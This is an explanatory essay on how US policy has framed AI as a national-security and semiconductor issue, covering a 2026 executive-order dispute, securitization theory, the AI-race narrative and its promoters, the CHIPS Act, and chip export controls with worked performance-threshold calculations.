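# AI as a national-security and semiconductor issue in US policy, and how that framing affects regulation

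## What does it mean to treat AI as a national-security issue?

In US policy, treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a national-security issue means presenting the technology, and the chips and electricity it runs on, mainly as a matter of the country's safety and its power relative to rivals, above all China. Officials of both parties have increasingly talked about AI this way since about 2017. They have used this framing to support restrictions on chip exports, faster permits for data centers, limits on state AI laws and government testing of the most capable models. Some of these policies add regulation and others remove it.

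A dispute from May 2026 shows how that can happen. President Donald Trump had invited technology executives to the White House on May 21 to watch him sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have created a voluntary review in which companies could show the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Officials had drafted it after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company limited who could use it. The White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their flights. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that the order could get in the way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on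 AI, had phoned the president that morning. Although a clause in the draft ruled out mandatory licensing, Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead.

Three days earlier, more than 60 Trump allies had asked for much stronger rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published parts of their letter, which the conservative group Humans First organized and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed. They wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release, because such models could soon help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they wrote that no private company should decide alone to release systems with major consequences for the country's "national security and stability."

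Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. It was still voluntary, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Trump continued to argue from competition after this compromise. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, he answered that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

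### Framing and securitization

Sacks and Bannon framed the issue differently. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. Sacks saw the problem as a shrinking lead caused by government delay. The signatories of the Humans First letter saw it as a dangerous capability in the hands of unaccountable companies. Neither side needed to say anything false, since China is a serious competitor and Mythos is a serious hacking tool. An opponent can accept every fact in a frame and still reject its conclusion, because a frame works by emphasis.

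Securitization is a stronger claim. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In the summary by Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an actor with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, which the theory calls the referent object. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures outside the normal rules become legitimate. The May dispute fits the scheme fairly well:

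| Part of the theory | Sacks's case against the order | The Humans First case for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor who names the threat | Sacks, with other technology executives | Bannon and the other signatories |
| Thing to be protected | America's lead in AI | The American public and its infrastructure |
| Threat | China overtaking the United States | Models that help attackers |
| Audience | Trump | Trump |
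| Measure | No government review that could delay a release | Mandatory testing and government approval |

The last row fits the account by Buzan and his co-authors least well. They described how security talk lets a state take special powers, but Sacks used it to ask the state to hold back. Perhaps the exceptional part of his case is the idea that a technology this powerful should escape the kind of checks that drugs and aircraft go through. The Humans First remedy is less exceptional than the language around it, since pre-market approval is routine in other industries.

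Buzan and his co-authors treated a declaration of threat as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as "I do" does at a wedding. Its success depends largely on the audience. If the audience rejects it, only a "securitizing move" has taken place. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* gives a successful example. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared that France was at war, and a state of emergency with wide police powers followed. By the same standard, the Humans First letter was a failed securitizing move, at least in May, because Trump did not adopt mandatory testing. Scholars still argue over whether the audience's agreement is enough for securitization or whether extraordinary measures must also follow. The dispute matters for AI because officials often use the language of survival to support fairly ordinary measures, such as a voluntary agreement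 or a quicker building permit.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Some discussions of security don't involve an enemy. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts on AI, distinguishing talk about threats from talk about risks, and both from normal politics.

Threat-based talk names an adversary, calls for urgent action and can justify secrecy or unconstrained power. For example, in a 2025 Paris speech quoted in Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who were turning AI into a weapon. Risk-based talk describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and calls for precautions and safety margins. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for "addressing AI systems' most pressing security risks," including risks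 in biotechnology and cybersecurity. In ordinary politics, people weigh competing goods and nobody's survival is at stake. When a White House economic adviser suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers," a familiar argument about government and markets that could apply equally well to other industries.

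Policy documents often mix these. The order Trump signed on June 2 refers to "new national security considerations" that agencies must handle together, which is risk language. The next sentence is a promise to deploy the best technology rapidly against "any and all threats to our country."

The thing to be protected, or referent object, can also be larger than a country. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, circulated a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Security scholars call this framing, in which the referent object is humanity, macrosecuritization. National and global security sometimes call for the same measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule forcing AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep those models from criminals. At other times the two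 conflict, because a government trying to beat a rival has reason to take fewer precautions and to distrust agreements. Shared vocabulary hides some of this conflict. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that the three use words such as "safety" for quite different objects of regulation.

### Frontier models and compute

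Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" that build them. Regulators cannot easily sort these models into civilian and military ones, because the same model can draft a contract, tutor a student and search software for flaws.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. They count it in operations, each an addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models that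 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Training a model at that scale takes a lot of hardware and electricity. A specialized AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, while 25,000 such chips would need about four months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them into data centers with very fast connections. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 25,000 chips draw 35 megawatts around the clock, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Serving the finished model to users takes more chips and more electricity. Governments can count, license or withhold chips, buildings and power lines much more easily than they can control a model, which can be copied across a border in minutes.

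### What the label unlocks, and who holds the powers

Treating something as a security matter lets officials use laws that they could not otherwise use. For AI, the best developed of these are export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a license before anyone may send them abroad or share them with foreign persons. These controls can cover AI models as well as chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The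 other is a BIS rule that lets the bureau tell a particular person that a particular export needs a license. Under these provisions, Commerce could act by sending a letter to one company, without a new statute or a public comment period.

Emergency and defense powers belong mostly to the president. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to support the 2023 reporting requirement. Some members of Congress want an emergency power specific to AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

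The Pentagon influences AI companies mainly through procurement, because it can refuse to buy from them. In March 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," a designation that can shut a supplier out of defense work (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). Classification lets agencies keep their tests and reasons secret. Under the May draft order, the National Security Agency would have led a classified process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but noted that officials can more easily favor some companies over others when the public cannot see the benchmark.

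The label also affects which agency tests AI models, because Commerce's claim to the job weakens as testing comes to look more like intelligence work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI cannot compel a company to take part. Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, and the intelligence agencies were competing with Commerce for control of testing while officials negotiated the May order.

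Congress writes the statutes behind all of these powers and can override state law. States cannot run export controls or classify information, but they can regulate companies that do business within their borders, and several have passed AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models and displace state AI laws. Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders, citing national security as a reason for binding federal standards and asking Congress to let states go further.

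### When everything is national security

Some critics think the national-security label has spread so far that it no longer helps anyone set priorities. The best-known version of this complaint is political scientist Daniel Drezner's *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2024. Drezner (2024) argues that the foreign-policy establishment keeps adding issues to national security and rarely removes any, because old problems seldom disappear and people of every political persuasion want the attention the label brings to their causes. Congress never settled the boundary either, and the National Security Act of 1947 greatly enlarged the field without defining the term. Drezner lists climate change, ransomware, critical minerals and AI among the additions, and concludes that the concept has become "increasingly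 meaningless" (quoted in Think Global Health).

Many examples support the complaint that the term "national security" is applied too broadly. Defense One's *How 'National Security' Took Over America* (2019) had already cited imported cars and the Chinese ownership of a dating app. In the May 2026 dispute, the label settled very little because both sides invoked it.

The reply is that a threat can be real whatever officials call it. Drezner partly agrees, accepting that globalization and rapid technological change have brought more unconventional threats. So does Wæver, who wrote that "lots of real threats exist" but thought it more fruitful to study how people construct threats than to judge which ones are genuine. Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* that somebody has to make that judgment, and that only a real threat can justify securitization. The response must also meet conditions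 that Floyd adapts from the ethics of war, a field concerned with just cause, right intention and proportion. For AI, this test is more demanding than asking whether the word "security" belongs. Sacks would have to show that a voluntary review of 90 days, or 30, could make the United States lose its lead. Bannon and the other signatories would have to show that the models are as dangerous as they say, and that nothing milder than government approval would contain them.

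## How did AI become a national-security issue in Washington?

The case David Sacks made to Trump in May 2026 was about nine years old. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest with the space race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a national-security summit that America's lead would last about five years before China caught up "extremely quickly." He cited Chinese policy as evidence, according to *Eric Schmidt says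 America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017).

An official Chinese document with a deadline helped anyone giving such warnings, but it could not show how close the two countries were. The Allen Institute made an early attempt to measure the gap by comparing scientific papers. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) cautions that such figures alone cannot establish which country is "ahead," or even whether it makes sense to treat the two as separate competitors.

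Liu cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch."

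Technology companies also used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that with too many restrictions on areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." An Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which included an answer in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the answer as "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Zuckerberg's argument was mainly about privacy and antitrust law, but companies later made much the same argument about AI rules.

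Trump's February 2019 executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, tied AI leadership to both economic and national security. It directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open more federal data and computing power to researchers, and lower barriers to the use of AI. It also ordered a plan to protect the American advantage from foreign rivals, without naming China. The Pentagon had a more practical worry, that technology companies would refuse to work with it. In 2018, Google had said it would not renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the military after many of its employees objected. Defense Secretary Mark Esper appealed to technology companies in 2019 to work with the armed forces, citing China's ambitions.

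### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 through the annual defense bill. Its mandate, reproduced in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, was to recommend ways of advancing AI to meet "the national security and defense needs of the United States." The law did not mention China, but according to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile of Schmidt, the commission's final report mentioned it more than 600 times.

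The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists among the members senior figures from four large sellers of cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby and Gilman Louie had both run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes or government. One of them, Jason Matheny, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank.

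Schmidt remained a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020 and still owned about $5.3 billion of its stock in 2022. Introducing a Pentagon general and a Google executive at a commission conference in 2019, he joked that he worked "with, and for, both of them." The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which obtained hundreds of pages of the commission's records after suing for them, objected that the industry was steering federal policy behind closed doors. A spokesperson answered that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves from conflicts. Northrop found no evidence that the government had favored any company in which Schmidt had invested. That finding doesn't fully answer the objection, because a commission could raise the whole industry's income without steering a contract to any one company.

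The final report appeared in March 2021. In a letter quoted by Chinascope, Schmidt told readers that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Their recommendations, as described by Northrop, Liu and VentureBeat, included:

- $8 billion a year for AI research and development at the Pentagon and $32 billion a year for non-defense research
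- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers
- a Digital Corps of short-term technical staff, and easier immigration for scientists and engineers
- automation of many intelligence tasks by 2030
- tighter export controls on the equipment used to make chips
- no ban on autonomous weapons

Much of the case for these measures depended on a forecast that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, told Northrop that people had an incentive to exaggerate Chinese capabilities and that the United States had "an enduring lead." He also doubted that AI would greatly affect national security in the next ten years, a forecast that looked poor by the time of Mythos. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council argued that Americans can't condemn what China does with AI and also describe the two countries as racing, because a race implies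 a shared goal. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that the competition was about values and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible use.

The commission had more effect than most. The best evidence is that 54 pieces of legislation it had written were law by June 2022, according to Northrop. Bajraktari and about a dozen other staff members moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Schmidt set up to continue the commission's work. Schmidt also organized a China Strategy Group in 2020 to advise the next administration, and two of the group's members, Matheny and Elizabeth Economy, joined that administration. Northrop cites a *Politico* report that more than a dozen employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had past ties to Schmidt, and that his philanthropic organization was indirectly paying two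 salaries there. The organization denied any impropriety and said that 20 groups had pooled money to help an underfunded office.

Another group had worked at CSET, Matheny's think tank. Liu, citing *Wired*, traces the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China back to several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Officials also later moved to AI companies. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, and Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon and White House official, has the same job at OpenAI, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

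### General AI changes the stakes

In 2021 the commissioners wrote that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and that competition over it "is not like the space race to the moon." Three years later, another commission that advises Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. By then, many people in Washington thought AGI might be close.

Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates a new era of US-China competition to the last months of 2022. The Biden administration announced its chip controls that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Liu describes three ideas that then spread among policymakers:

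- **Short timelines:** AGI will arrive soon.
- **Fast takeoff:** once it exists, AI will improve very quickly, because AI systems will do the research that produces better ones.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance.

Together these ideas made being second much more frightening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. That might be enough to locate a rival's nuclear submarines or build a working missile shield. On these assumptions, a government has reason both to hurry and to slow its rival down.

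Each assumption is open to dispute. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant inventions have to get through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligent AI, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If these skeptics are right, the China argument returns to something like its 2021 version, in which AI matters a great deal but nobody gains a permanent advantage from it.

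Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for urgency in "Situational Awareness," a long essay published in June 2024. Extrapolating from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. Automated AI research could then produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year or so. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to notice and make an all-out effort, with help from stolen American research. "The free world's very survival is at stake," he wrote. He wanted much better security at AI companies and a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply, and he predicted that the US government would run the final stage of development. He also argued that a comfortable lead over China would leave time to solve technical safety problems before deploying dangerous systems. Shortly after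 publishing the essay, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Liu reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that October, crediting the idea to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The allies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. This would give them a stronger military and let them offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits. In Liu's summary, authoritarian governments would have to become liberal democracies to get that share. In December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a related proposal, urging the United States to work with allies "to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Schmidt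 and Matheny, by then the head of RAND, were two of its four authors.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a defense priority rating that would put AI suppliers' orders ahead of others. This was a looser model than the wartime project, and the commission did not propose building AGI in a government laboratory.

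Some prominent China hawks disliked this plan. In the same month, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States had fallen behind, partly because China had more electric power and subsidized AI companies (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Yet by March, Schmidt and Wang had joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025). They expected rivals to respond to an American bid for dominance with sabotage or worse. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, and that the winner might lose control of the system it built.

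Biden's advisers had already accepted much of the race argument. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that the administration's moves were "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch," as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The reporters were paraphrasing private briefings, in which officials also raised ethics, misinformation and job losses. In his farewell address that month, Biden said that AI needed safeguards and that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. His 2023 executive order and 2024 national-security memorandum had also combined safety measures with competition.

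Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." He made the same argument over the phone in May 2026.

### Who built the narrative?

One scholarly account of the years 2015 to 2023, based on a critical review of policy documents, news coverage, public statements and institutional changes, gives Schmidt a decisive role. On this account, hybrid figures who combined technical expertise, experience running companies and access to policymakers built and spread the idea of a US-China AI race. The idea did not originate with government departments working from the top down or with ordinary lobbyists. Schmidt is the account's leading example because he recast a specialized technology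 as an existential contest that required huge public investment.

The nature of AI partly explains this success. Its future is speculative, it is hard to understand, it has uses almost everywhere, and private companies hold much of the knowledge about it. Officials therefore need advice from people with a stake in the outcome. When those people go on to shape public institutions, independent expertise becomes even scarcer and the government relies more on their advice.

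Schmidt's career fits this description well, but officials also influenced him. As Google's chief executive, he had wanted the company to stay in China even after a major cyberattack in 2009. Defense Secretary Ash Carter persuaded a reluctant Schmidt to chair a Pentagon advisory board in 2016, and Schmidt then toured more than 100 military bases and heard briefings from senior officials. People who know him told Northrop that this experience was a call to action. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, then recruited him for the commission, according to AI Today (2025). Officials were already worried about military technology when they sought out someone like Schmidt, and they may have influenced his views as much as he influenced theirs.

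"When the Chips are Down", an April 2026 working paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, covers more of the industry than the first study. It describes technology companies and their allies as "power brokers" in the supposed race and traces how the industry used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's *Transformer* article, which draws heavily on the paper, uses congressional testimony, advertisements, lobbying submissions, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists.

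Rival groups used competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Under Biden, a group that included Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Anthropic favored restricting China's access to chips, partly because some of them thought AGI was near. Under Trump, Sacks and other officials with ties to technology investors wanted to sell American chips and AI widely, which Nvidia also supported. The China argument was also useful in domestic policy. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every policy proposal to it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

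Liu and her co-authors also think the story misdescribes China, whose policies have emphasized spreading AI through the economy more than reaching AGI first. They argue that the story undermines cooperation on safety and could become self-fulfilling if each government races because it believes the other is racing.

This evidence shows that companies often made the argument and that many of them stood to gain. It is weaker evidence that the argument changed policy. For example, Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Both won large contracts while the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying may have helped, but a military that saw AI improving would probably have wanted more of it anyway. If Samm Sacks is right, a mention of China in a document may also be poor evidence of why its author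 wanted the policy, since everyone has reason to include one.

The national-security argument has not always helped the technology industry. In 2021 twelve former senior defense officials warned that antitrust bills would weaken the United States against China, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to groups funded by or linked to large technology companies. But the AI Now Institute notes that Biden's competition order that July had rejected this reasoning, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The chip controls are harder to explain by industry influence alone, because they cost American chipmakers sales. One part of the industry may have prevailed over another, or officials may have acted on their own convictions.

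Sincere belief and self-interest are also hard to separate because they usually lead people to the same position. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who worked with Schmidt on the China Strategy Group, called him "100 percent sincere." Critics noticed that Schmidt's concern about China led him to say Washington should focus on competition rather than regulating big technology companies, but he could still have been sincere. Aschenbrenner may well have invested in chips and power because he believed his own essay. Motives are easier to judge when people argue against their apparent interests. The warning against a Manhattan Project may be such a case, since Wang's company already sold to the Pentagon and might have expected work from a huge federal program.

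Officials had reasons of their own to worry about China, including cyberattacks, theft of technology and its growing military. The race story also appears in governments' own publications. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) reconstructs American, Chinese and European narratives from government documents and strategy papers, and suggests that a desire for status may help drive the competition. That desire could exist without encouragement from companies, although companies can exploit it.

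"When the Chips are Down" also has ties to a funder of the organizations it discusses. Hashim edits *Transformer*, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government, all of which Liu discusses as part of the Biden-era network. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses these links. The article criticizes a strategy that the foundation's grantees helped develop, so the links don't point to an obvious bias in the foundation's favor. But the foundation works on global catastrophic risks, and many people in that field share the article's concern that an AI race makes safety cooperation harder.

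## Why are chips at the center of US AI policy?

Chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold from a rival, because algorithms, data and finished models can be sent as files. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so sales leave invoices and shipping records. Engineers can also measure a chip's speed, so regulators can specify exactly which chips are too fast to sell to which buyers.

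Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost well over $100 million each, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019.

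The United States applies its export controls to foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims the right to license the export of certain products that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American software or equipment, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells in Malaysia.

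### The CHIPS and Science Act

The same concentration makes the United States vulnerable. American factories' share of the world's chip production fell from about 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, by the industry's own count, and they made almost none of the most advanced processors. A chip shortage during the pandemic stopped production at car plants. Defense officials were more worried that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips for American weapons as well as phones.

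Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and about $11 billion for research programs at the Commerce Department. Companies could also claim a 25% tax credit for building and equipping factories. Most of the $280 billion that politicians often quoted was science funding, which Congress authorized but still had to appropriate each year. Any company that took a subsidy had to promise not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The largest awards went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion).

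Seventeen Republican senators voted for the CHIPS and Science Act, although many in their party disliked subsidies to particular industries. Sponsors such as Todd Young of Indiana had presented it as a response to China. This is one of the clearer cases of the security argument widening a coalition, though the prospect of factories in their home states also gave some senators a reason to support the act.

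Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025 and asked Congress to repeal it. Congress instead raised the act's tax credit to 35% that July. In August the administration converted $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received into a stake of about 10% in the company. The money included $3.2 billion for a program to make chips for the military. Under Biden, the government had subsidized Intel and attached conditions to the money. As a shareholder, the government now also gains when Intel's share price rises, and it writes the rules on what Intel and its competitors may export.

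Trump preferred tariffs to subsidies for bringing factories back to the United States. After threatening a tariff of about 100% on chips in 2025, he imposed a much narrower one in January 2026 under a law on imports that threaten national security. It put 25% on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centers, so it did little to raise the price of foreign chips for American AI companies. It served mainly to collect money on chips that passed through the United States on the way to China.

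### From the A100 to the H20

The modern export controls began on October 7, 2022, two months after Biden signed the CHIPS Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to send China the most powerful AI chips, the machines for making advanced chips, and parts for supercomputers. Americans also needed a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The new rules applied to all of China, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. BIS would review most license applications with a presumption of denial.

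The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company soon sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but had slower connections. To cover such chips, BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and relied on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP.

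The definition, which sits in a technical note to the control list, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Bit length is the size of those numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest score it gets at any of them. Nvidia's data sheets already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length.

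The H100's data sheet lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparse" data, in which half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The control rule uses the speed for dense data, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 set in the 2023 rule. The H800 calculates at the same speed, so it also exceeds the threshold.

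Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area of about 814 square millimeters, is 2.9. BIS had also set lower thresholds that combined TPP and performance density. One began at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, and another at a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. The H20 fell below the first by 32 points of TPP and below the second by 0.3 of density.

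The H20 was still useful because running a finished model often depends less on calculation speed than on how quickly the chip can read from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. TPP does not account for memory. BIS began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but only when companies shipped it separately from a processor, so the H20 remained legal to sell.

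### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

By then officials also worried about Chinese companies buying or renting chips in other countries. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let the United States and 18 close partners buy chips freely, blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It would also have required licenses to export the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

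The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply. Two days before the deadline, in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and governments in the middle group had protested it. That same week, Trump toured the Persian Gulf and announced plans to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of chips.

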